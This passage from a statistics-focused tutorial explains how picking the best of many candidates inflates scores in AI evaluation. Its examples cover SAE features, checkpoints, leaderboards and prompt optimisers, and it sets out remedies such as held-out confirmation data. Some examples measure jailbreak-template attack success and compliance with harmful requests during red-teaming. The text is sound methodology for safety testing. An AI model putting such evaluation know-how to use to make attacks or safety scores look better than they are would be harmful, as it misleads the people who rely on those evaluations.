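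## Interpretability features: finding one among thousands and testing it on the same examples

SAE probes rarely did better than ordinary probes, but researchers also use single SAE features to explain what a model represents or to change its behaviour. They rank the SAE's features on labelled examples, keep the top few, and report how strongly these correlate with the label, how well a written explanation of them scores, or what happens when they *steer* with one (add its direction to the model's activations). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes much the same routine. Researchers search in a similar way through neurons (the individual numbers in a model's activations) and attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another).

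### How strong a chance association can be

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, none of them related to deception, and a researcher has 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses. If the researcher tests every feature at the 1% significance level, about 164 will pass.

The correlation between an unrelated feature and the label has a standard error of about 1/√200, or 0.071. If the errors are normal and independent, the largest of the 16,384 correlations, ignoring signs, will on average be 4.1 standard errors from zero, or 0.29. A feature with that correlation would separate the deceptive responses from the honest ones with an AUROC of about 0.67, but its AUROC on new responses would be 0.5. Searching 1,024 attention heads instead of 16,384 features would only reduce the largest correlation to about 0.24. Keeping all the features but collecting 2,000 responses instead of 200 would reduce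 it to 0.09.

The search can also miss a real feature. If the dictionary contains one feature with a true correlation of 0.2, at least one useless feature will outrank it about 90% of the time. Retesting on 200 new responses would remove nearly all the useless features, since on average fewer than one of the 164 would pass again with the same sign. But the real feature has only about a 60% chance of passing each test, so it could easily be lost too.

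Rarely active features can score much higher by chance than the normal approximation predicts. Suppose only 4 of the 200 responses are deceptive and a feature is active on just one response. If that response happens to be deceptive, the correlation is 0.50, seven standard errors from zero. Each such feature has a 2% chance of this, so about 20 in every 1,000 will reach that correlation by chance.

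The problem is worse with *enrichment*, which measures how much more common the label is among the examples that activate a feature than among all examples. The same coincidence gives an enrichment of 50, the highest possible value here. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) linked each SAE feature to the next token for which it was most enriched, and took the 150 most enriched features from each of four SAEs. For 191 of these 600 features, the token was too rare in the test data to measure the effect.

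### False discovery rates and decoy features

A researcher who wants a list of features, and can accept a few mistakes, can control the *false discovery rate* (FDR). This is the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. The usual method is Benjamini-Hochberg. The researcher calculates a p-value for each of the K features, which is the probability that an unrelated feature would show an association at least as strong, and sorts them from smallest to largest. The next step is to find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

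q × k/K,

where q is the acceptable FDR. The researcher then selects the first k features.

If all 16,384 features are useless, the hundredth-smallest p-value will be about 0.006. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit at that position is 0.0006 for q = 10%, so the p-value is about ten times too large, as are the others throughout the list. If the features are independent, the method has a 90% chance of selecting nothing. If 100 of the features are real and have very strong associations, it selects about 111, of which about 11 are false. Testing each feature at the 1% level without correction would select about 263, of which 62% would be false.

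Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't correct the scores of the features it selects. A feature with a true correlation of 0.2 is more likely to be selected when its measured correlation is 0.3, so the reported correlations will still be too high. A confidence interval for a single winner needs a separate correction. Benjamini-Hochberg also usually tests each feature separately, so a feature can pass just because it tends to be active together with one that matters.

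The *model-X knockoff* method deals with this second problem by asking whether a feature helps to predict the label once all the other features are known. It has four steps:

1. Make a decoy, or knockoff, for every feature without looking at the labels. The decoys must resemble the features so closely that swapping any feature with its decoy would leave the joint distribution of all the features and decoys unchanged.
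2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and decoys together.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the decoy's weight from the size of the feature's weight. Call the difference W. If a feature is useless, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Choose the smallest cut-off t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ t.

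Step 4 works because the number of decoys that win by a wide margin is a rough estimate of how many useless features won by the same margin. The added 1 makes the rule slightly stricter. It also means that, with q at 10%, the method selects either no features or at least ten, so it is poorly suited to finding a single deception feature.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features and selected 129 (25.2%) at a target FDR of 10%. Under the selection rule, this means that decoys won by the required margin at most 11 times.

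The 10% figure depends on the decoys being realistic, which is doubtful. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the same means and approximately the same correlations as the real features. SAE activations are usually zero and otherwise positive, while normal decoys are almost never exactly zero and are often negative. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of sentences, but its decoy would have been non-zero on almost all of them. Swapping the two would be easy to detect, so step 1 fails, and a useless feature may no longer have an even chance of beating its decoy. The true FDR could be higher or lower than 10%. Running the procedure on shuffled labels would be a partial check, because every feature it selected would then be a false discovery.

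Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but writes in the introduction that the guarantee does not assume normality. The second statement is true of knockoffs in general but not of these decoys.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the tested features carry no relevant signal does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not misses. It can reject two useful features because each makes the other redundant. Enkhbayar's evidence for a clear separation between selected and rejected features is circular. W was on average 5.4 times as large for the selected features as its typical size for the rejected ones, but the features were selected using W, and choosing the top quarter of pure normal noise would already give a ratio of about 2. The paper's only accuracy figure, 77.4%, comes from the sentences the classifier was trained on.

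### A search with separate data for discovery and validation

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos, particles that occasionally produce flashes of light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. They divided a million simulated events into five sets to keep the stages of their search for interpretable latents separate.

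| Share of events | Use |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the SAE |
| 10% | Choosing the SAE's settings |
| 7% | Finding candidate features |
| 6% | Checking those candidates |
| 2% | Changing features to see the effect on the model's output |

The SAE had 1,024 features. To become a main candidate, a feature needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery events. It also had to still separate the two classes when the researchers compared only events that were alike in other ways, such as total brightness. They then scored the candidates on the validation events without reselecting features or adjusting thresholds.

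The AUROCs hardly changed between the discovery and validation events. Feature 640, which responds to bright events with little noise, went from 0.913 to 0.911, and feature 195, which responds to dim, noisy events, went from 0.832 to 0.840. Selection should have inflated the scores only slightly, because the discovery set had about 70,000 events and the next-best feature for clean events scored only 0.698, far below feature 640. With only 200 examples, a score of 0.698 would have been hard to distinguish from the highest chance score among thousands of useless features.

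Comparing similar events ruled out candidates that testing on a fresh sample would not have ruled out. Feature 946 was active on only 1.4% of events, but that is nearly 1,000 events, so the enrichment of 15.2 among its strongest activations, almost the same as feature 640's, was probably not due to chance. However, its AUROC fell to 0.51 in the strictest matched comparison, which suggests that it mostly tracked some other property of clean events.

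The validation events also couldn't show whether the features depended on one particular SAE, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained three more SAEs with different random seeds. A counterpart of feature 640 appeared in all three and passed every check in two of them. Feature 195 had counterparts in only two, and neither passed every check. Feature 195's score of 0.840 is a fair estimate for the original SAE, but a researcher who trains a new SAE shouldn't expect to find an equally good feature.

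### Features that hold up but have little effect

Feature 640 passed its test on new events, but the model barely used it to estimate direction. Removing it (*ablation*) increased the average error by 0.034 degrees, while removing unrelated features that were active about equally often increased it by 0.024 degrees. Replacing the whole summary behind the model's estimate with an average summary moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees.

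The researchers then trained a second output on the same summary to predict the size of the direction error. Removing feature 640 raised this predicted error by about a third. So whether a feature is causal depends on which output is being measured.

If a feature fails on fresh examples, its original score was probably due to luck, provided there are enough fresh examples and they come from the same source as the originals. Feature 640, by contrast, really was associated with clean events, and testing it on more events would only have confirmed this. The researchers had to change the feature to find out that it had almost no effect on the estimated direction.

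*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested how often strongly enriched features have the expected effect. It chose the features on one set of texts and ablated them on another. A feature counted as supported if removing it made the linked token harder to predict and hurt prediction more there than elsewhere. Of the 405 features it could test, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of other features with similar activity. Enrichment is therefore useful evidence that a feature has the expected effect, but not enough to establish it.

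Some of those failures may come from the test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also ablated directions that should have affected the linked tokens. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller of the paper's two models, but often gave the wrong result in the larger one. In the smaller model, 40% of the enriched features had the expected effect. Activating features where they are normally inactive had a 65% success rate, higher than removing them.

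Guo and colleagues compared how strongly features were associated with right answers and how much they affected them, in four language models and on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure effects. One method ranked features by a regression coefficient, which describes how the probability of the right answer varies with a feature's activation across prompts. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient typically overestimated the effect of steering with the feature by a factor of 130 to 400.

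The winner's curse explains very little of this. Guo and colleagues' figures imply that the average coefficient shrank by only about 3% to 16% when remeasured on the new prompts. The associations mostly held up, but a coefficient does not measure the effect of steering. It can be large because the feature is correlated with other parts of the activations that affect the answer.

A better forecast comes from the gradient, which tells researchers how a small change in the activations would alter the model's output. For ablations of single features, it got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a forecast based on association. (The second range is below 50% partly because the association-based forecast was often zero, which counted as wrong.)

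Choosing features by their estimated effect can still produce a winner's curse, since an effect measured on a few prompts is noisy too. Guo and colleagues avoided this by choosing sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablating them on others. Sets chosen with gradients had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. In 23 of the 28, sets chosen with gradients also did better than sets chosen by an association method that accounts for dependence between features, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

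An SAE feature can match the direction of a true feature without detecting when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial network whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that closely matched a true feature had no effect when removed, because they were never active when the true feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, the same was true of 17 of 22. Some of these features could still be used for steering, so a feature can seem unimportant when removed but important when added.

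### Explanations written from the strongest examples

To describe a feature in words, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes an explanation. A language model can then use the explanation to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

If a paper presents only the best-explained features, their scores are subject to the winner's curse. Suppose 1,000 explanations are all right 70% of the time, and a researcher tests each on 20 texts. About eight of them will get at least 19 right. On new texts, those eight would be right about 70% of the time.

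Testing an explanation on new texts of the same kind won't show whether it fits other kinds of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early Google language model. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with dates and described events, while the top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

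The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. They did so about as often, 82% of the time, in the top sets for random directions in the model's activations, so the 80% result is not good evidence that the neurons have meanings. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections.

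Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Different collections also occupy different regions, so the pattern changes with the collection. A new sample of Quora questions would probably have produced more questions about songs, so this is distribution shift rather than the winner's curse. The ten strongest examples were also only 0.006% of the Quora questions, and they reveal little about what moderate activation means.

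Even a good score on held-out text doesn't show that another SAE would contain the same feature. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Explanation scores did not rise steadily with more data, and SAEs trained on less sometimes scored higher than the reference. But for one type of SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. Less data doesn't explain all of the mismatch, because SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds also learn substantially different features.

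## Checkpoints and successive versions: reusing one evaluation set again and again

Probe layers and SAE features are parts of one model. Developers also choose between whole models, such as the checkpoints from one training run.

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints during safety training and tests each on the same 100 harmful requests. Every checkpoint has a true compliance rate of 20%, so each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points. With independent errors, the lowest rate would be about 7.5 points too low on average. But neighbouring checkpoints differ only by some small updates to the same weights, so they tend to comply with the same requests. If the correlation is 0.9, the lowest rate is only about 2.4 points too low, and the developer reports 17.6%. (As with probe layers, using a single correlation is a simplification.)

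Varying seeds and hyper-parameters adds candidates that have less in common than checkpoints from the same run. A developer who tries six learning rates with five seeds each has 30 runs and 600 checkpoints. If the correlation is 0.5 between runs and still 0.9 within a run, the lowest of the 600 rates will be nearly 8 points too low, so the developer reports about 12%. Most of this error comes from the number of runs, since the lowest rate among the 30 final checkpoints would still be almost 6 points too low.

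Testing the winning checkpoint on new requests gives a fair estimate of that model's performance but, as with SAE features, doesn't estimate what another team would get by repeating the training. To support a claim about the training method, the developer would have to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoint, and average the results.

### When the best checkpoint really is better

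A large gap between the best and last checkpoints need not be due to luck. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to withstand small image changes designed to fool it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best checkpoint misclassified 43.2% of test images under this kind of attack. By the end of training, this robust test error had risen to 51.4%.

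To test whether they could choose a good checkpoint without the test images, they trained another network and set aside 1,000 training images for choosing. The checkpoint that did best on those images had a robust test error of 46.9%, and the lowest test error of any checkpoint was 46.7%. Choosing on the test images would therefore have lowered the error by only 0.2 points, so almost all of the 8.2-point gap in the main experiment was probably real damage from training too long.

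The choice of checkpoint still distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, a newer method, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which researchers generally regarded as a substantial advance on standard adversarial training. That figure depended on stopping early, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped standard adversarial training at its best checkpoint, using the same network and attack, its error was 42.3%. Much of the apparent advance seems to have come from comparing TRADES at its best checkpoint with standard training at its last.

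### Choosing with information from the target

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine ways of training image classifiers to work on an unfamiliar kind of image, such as cartoons after training on photographs, paintings and sketches. They tried 20 random hyper-parameter settings per method. Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy when they chose the setting using images like those in training, and 68.9% when they chose it using images of the unfamiliar kind.

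The second rule gained these 1.9 points by making better choices, using information that nobody would have about a truly new kind of image. The gain isn't inflation, because the images used for choosing were separate from those used for scoring. Two of the seven datasets account for most of it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also reports that, under any one selection rule, no method beat standard training by more than a point on average. A researcher who tuned a new method on the target images and the baseline on the training images could therefore easily report an improvement that came only from the tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that testing on several unfamiliar kinds of image at once reduces the advantage of tuning on target images, since it is harder for one setting to suit them all.

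A similar choice arose in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an early alignment experiment in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The researchers measured the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). A PGR of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from the true labels.

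On language tasks, stopping at the checkpoint that scored best against the true test labels gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping at the checkpoint that agreed best with the weak labels. The researchers called choosing by the true labels "cheating" and used it only to show how much the strong model was overfitting to its supervisor's mistakes. Someone supervising a model on questions that people can't answer would have no true labels for choosing a checkpoint.

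Some of the 10 or 15 points may also be luck, since the same test labels chose the checkpoint and scored it. PGR magnifies small errors. If the weak supervisor is 70% accurate and training on true labels would give 80%, one lucky point of accuracy adds 10 points of PGR. Theory also gives reason to expect a real benefit, because *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with plentiful data, early stopping can produce a strong model that outperforms its weak supervisor.

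### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking the public to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

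To see how much two scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points. Two identical copies should then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

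Each version on the site gets its own voters and questions, so the errors are much closer to independent than when a developer tests checkpoints on one set of requests. With 27 equally good versions, the best score would be about 21 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, the best score will rise further, but part of that rise will reflect a real difference. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

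The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are hard to use, because the paper gives two conflicting results. Its summary puts the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody can calculate the actual inflation from their data. (Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

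### Keeping each version that beats the last

In most development, a team repeatedly changes something, tests the new version on the same evaluation set and keeps it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang studied this with language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model was given its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program scored all four on a selection set that stayed the same for all 20 rounds, and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction.

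The main study, planned in writing before it began, used two small Qwen2.5 models and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and school mathematics. Selection sets had 16, 64 or 256 items, with eight runs for each size. The study measured the true accuracy of the result on another 600 items per task that played no part in the selection. The examples of mistakes came from a separate set, so a larger selection set didn't give the model more to learn from.

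The table gives averages in percentage points. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the 600 held-out items. The real gain is the final instruction's accuracy on the held-out items minus the starting instruction's accuracy on the same items.

| Task (model size) | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 64 items | Real gain, 256 items |
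|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (1.5B) | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| Question types (7B) | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Bank messages (1.5B) | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics (1.5B) | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the selection set, and 1 to 5 points with 256. On the bank messages, a developer using 16 items would have seen the score on the selection set rise by 12.5 points over the run, while the instructions became no better. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions for the question-sorting task, but not clearly for the other two tasks.

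With 16 items, the inflation relative to the starting instruction grew over the rounds, averaging 7.6 points in the first three and 13.6 in the last ten. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items, the first rewrites often helped, at least when sorting questions. After the first round, most of the rewrites available to the loop did harm, and only 4% to 39%, depending on the model and task, were better than the instruction they would have replaced.

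Crude starting instructions, such as "Classify the question", left a lot of room for real improvement. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a starting instruction that was already good, the measured gains in the first four runs with 16 items averaged 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank messages, but the true changes were −2.2 and 0.0. A team improving a system that already works well is therefore more likely to be misled.

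Two widely used prompt optimisers had the same problem. GEPA rewrites instructions after examining failures, and MIPROv2 searches through a fixed pool of proposed instructions. With 16 validation items, GEPA overstated its improvement by 26.5 points on questions in its longer runs, and MIPROv2 overstated its own by 6.6 points on bank messages. In shorter runs on mathematics, GEPA's validation scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for instructions that were actually 0.9 points worse. (GEPA's creators reported their published results on separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on those.)

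GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set. A fixed number of tests can cover many candidates on 16 items each or a few candidates on 256, and checking more candidates seems to have made up for the noisier choices. So a small selection set can be reasonable for search, even though its scores are a poor measure of the result.

### How a lucky version can block a better one

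A version that won partly by luck sets too high a standard for its successors. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection items right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% needs 13 right answers to replace it, and has a 25% chance of getting them if its errors are independent of the current instruction's. If the current instruction had scored 10, which is close to its true accuracy, the rewrite's chance of replacing it would have been 66%.

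A lucky high score also keeps out bad rewrites. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 50% has about a 10% chance of beating a score of 10 but only a 1% chance of beating 12. When most rewrites are harmful, this protection may outweigh the missed improvements.

Hu and Tang call this effect *lock-in* and offer it as a possible explanation for their results. In the runs where they scored every rewrite on held-out items, 61% of rewrites appeared to beat the current instruction in the first round, but only 1.7% did in the last ten. The share that did better on the held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%. However, most of that 16% were ahead by less than the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real improvements. Drawing new selection items in every round would prevent lock-in, but in the one setting where they tried this, with three runs, it did not increase the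 final gain.

They also tested stricter rules for accepting a change. One required a statistically significant improvement. Another, select-then-confirm, chose the best rewrite on half the items and adopted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. A third estimated each rewrite's true effect from its score and how helpful rewrites had been in earlier trial runs. None reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs.

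With 16 items, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind the simple rule on average, and the estimation rule ended 2.1 points behind. Both differences could be due to chance. The significance test did clearly worse on questions, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. It accepted only three changes across those 16 runs, so it rejected most of the good rewrites along with the bad ones. A stricter rule can reduce false gains, but 16 items still provide too little information to recognise the real ones.

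Scoring only the starting instruction and a late one on 64 unused items did help. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and, for runs with 16 selection items, cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is about as large as many of the gains.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

The formulas for picking the best of K candidates assume someone could have listed the candidates before seeing any scores. In repeated rounds, earlier scores influence what people try next. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse, and it can bias the final score much more than picking the best of a fixed list does.

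*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit a leaderboard. A participant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits a final list that takes their majority answer on each item. The majority vote adds up the kept lists' small advantages over chance. With 4,000 items and 1,000 random lists, the final list would score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single random list. On new items, both would be right half the time.

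The same thing can happen when no one intends to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. This is double dipping, as in the brain-imaging studies, even though it looks like a sensible precaution. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

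Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout data. The analyst can use the training data freely. When the analyst asks how well a classifier does, the program compares its average score on the two sets:

1. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the holdout data roughly agree.
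2. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them concern classifiers that overfit the training data. In the simulation, the program prevented the false 63% result, though with a threshold of 4 points its answers could be off by about that much. The analyst could still find a good classifier when 20 of the variables really were related to the label.

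The proof requires far more data than a typical safety evaluation has. For 100 questions, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem needs about 1.4 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and they used much looser ones in their simulation.

The Ladder reveals less and gives a weaker guarantee. It shows a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the developer can't learn anything from small ups and downs. Suppose a developer's lowest compliance rate so far is 12% and the margin is 3 points. The Ladder still shows 12% after a new version scores 10%, but it shows 9% if the new version scores 8%.

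The Ladder guarantees only that the displayed best score is close to the true score of the best submission so far. It doesn't give an accurate score for every submission. In return, the possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, k. With n items, the error is at most about

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

up to a constant factor. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote trick can produce an error that grows like √(k/n).

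Because of the cube root, halving this error limit takes about eight times as many items, rather than the four times a square root would require. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives the same relationship and shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. For 100 submissions, a total error of 10 points and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 35,000 items.

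Blum and Hardt also provide a version that sets its own margin, showing a new score only when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In simulations with 4,000 items, the majority-vote trick largely failed against this version. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the sample is small, which is when a developer most needs the protection.

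### Why large benchmarks held up

Despite these examples, heavy reuse has often done little harm in practice. Researchers had been choosing image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test set for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set from the same kind of photographs. Accuracy dropped by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have had the largest drops, because they came after more rounds of selection, but their drops were smaller.

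*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the test to ImageNet and found almost exactly the same ranking of models on the new images. Each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive reuse did not cause the drop in accuracy.

Competitions give a more mixed picture. Kaggle, which hosts them, shows participants a public score on part of the test data and decides the final ranking on the rest. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality contest with 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries did slightly worse on the 3,600 public items than on the 8,400 private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. But in a physics contest with almost 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine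 Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. A few striking failures can't show how common overfitting is, and neither can the competitions that *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) selected for having the largest gaps between public and private scores.

Blum and Hardt suggest that many people follow something like the Ladder without knowing it, because they only check whether a new version is well ahead of the old one. This habit reduces overfitting on a set of any size, as does the similarity between models' mistakes, which Mania and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

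### Whether small safety evaluations will hold up too

The size of the image benchmarks probably matters more. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good classifiers with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. On a test with 100 items, the standard error would be 22 times as large. The lack of overfitting on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about small tests.

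Hu and Tang's results support this. Their loops checked only whether a new version beat the old one, though without the Ladder's margin, and the rewrites made many of the same mistakes. Average inflation across the four settings was still 16.7 points with 16 items, 7.7 with 64 and 2.6 with 256. A similar loop with 100 items would probably inflate scores by between 2.6 and 7.7 points. However, these tests measured accuracy, and compliance rates near zero have less room to fall by luck.

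The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and then acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If every entry had a true score of 50% and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, selection alone would make the best score almost 9 points too high. The entries' true scores differed, which would reduce this inflation, but participants who learned from earlier scores could have increased it.

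The size of the error depends on how many versions a team tries and how many requests it tests them on. Suppose every version has a true compliance rate of 10%, and the correlation between versions' measured rates is 0.8. The lowest measured rate among five versions tested on 500 requests will be about 0.7 points too low on average, which hardly matters. Among 100 versions tested on 50 requests, the lowest will be 4 to 5 points too low on average, so the chosen model will appear to comply about half as often as it really does.

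Safety teams may also read the failures and train the model to avoid them, which the image researchers mostly couldn't do. Suppose a model complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests, and the team adds those 10 to the training data with refusals as the answers. If the model learns only to refuse those 10, its next score on the same set will be 0%, while its compliance rate on new requests stays at about 10%. This contamination can do more damage than choosing a lucky version. Hu and Tang avoided it in their main study by drawing the examples of mistakes from a separate set.

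## Separate data for choosing and for confirming

A team that has chosen a template, probe or checkpoint by its score can find out how good it really is by testing it on data that played no part in the choice. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into selection data and confirmation data, before anyone looks at a score.
2. Search freely on the selection data.
3. Freeze the winner and everything else that affects its score, such as the judge, the number of attempts per request and, for a probe, the sign and alarm threshold.
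4. Score the winner once on the confirmation data and report the result, whatever it is.

In the example with 20 equally good templates, the winner's ASR on its 50 selection requests is about 53% on average. On new requests it will average 40%, its true ASR. This would still hold if the team had tried 20,000 templates, or had rewritten them again and again after studying the failures. Once the search is over, the winner is a single fixed template, and the new requests are a random sample that had no influence on which template it is. If W is the winner,

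E[score of W on the confirmation data | selection data] = true ASR of W.

The team therefore doesn't need to know how many candidates it tried or how correlated they were.

Xu and colleagues used this kind of split to measure the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks. They randomly divided each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the language models on one half and scored them again on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the top-ranked model scored 2.38 points higher on the half used for ranking than on the other half. For models ranked second to fifth, the difference was between 1.1 and 1.4 points. Halving the number of tasks multiplies the inflation by about 1.4, so the top scores on the full benchmarks were probably about 1.7 points too high.

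### How a confirmation goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to test another template when the first confirmation result is low. Suppose the team dismisses any confirmed ASR below 40% as a fluke, tests the runner-up on another 50 new requests and reports that result instead. If both templates have a true ASR of 40%, the reported figure will be 2.8 points too high on average. Each test is unbiased, but the reported figure is not, because the team replaces low first results and keeps high ones.

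Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, treat any score that guides a choice as part of development. By that rule, a team that changes its template after a disappointing confirmation has turned those requests into selection data, and it needs new ones for the next confirmation. (The reusable holdout is a way of rationing such looks.)

Duplicate requests cause a similar problem. If 20 of the 50 confirmation requests are copies of selection requests, and the model responds to them as it did before, the winner's luck on those 20 will be counted again, and the confirmed ASR will be about 5 points too high. Random splitting doesn't prevent this, so the team has to look for copies and close paraphrases before it divides the data.

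Dropping failures also biases the score. A template that succeeds on 20 of 50 requests has an ASR of 40%. If the team discards eight of the failures because the model's response was cut off or off topic, the ASR becomes 20 out of 42, or 48%. Some exclusions are legitimate, but the team should write the exclusion rule beforehand and apply it to successes too.

### What the new data should contain

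The simplest check is to send the same 50 requests again and judge the new responses. If the winner's luck came entirely from the model's random choice of words, its ASR will fall from 53% to about 40%. But the 50 requests may also suit that template by chance. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, all the luck comes from the requests, and the ASR will stay at 53%. If the two sources contribute equally to the variance, the ASR will fall only to about 46.5%, so new requests are needed to remove both kinds of luck.

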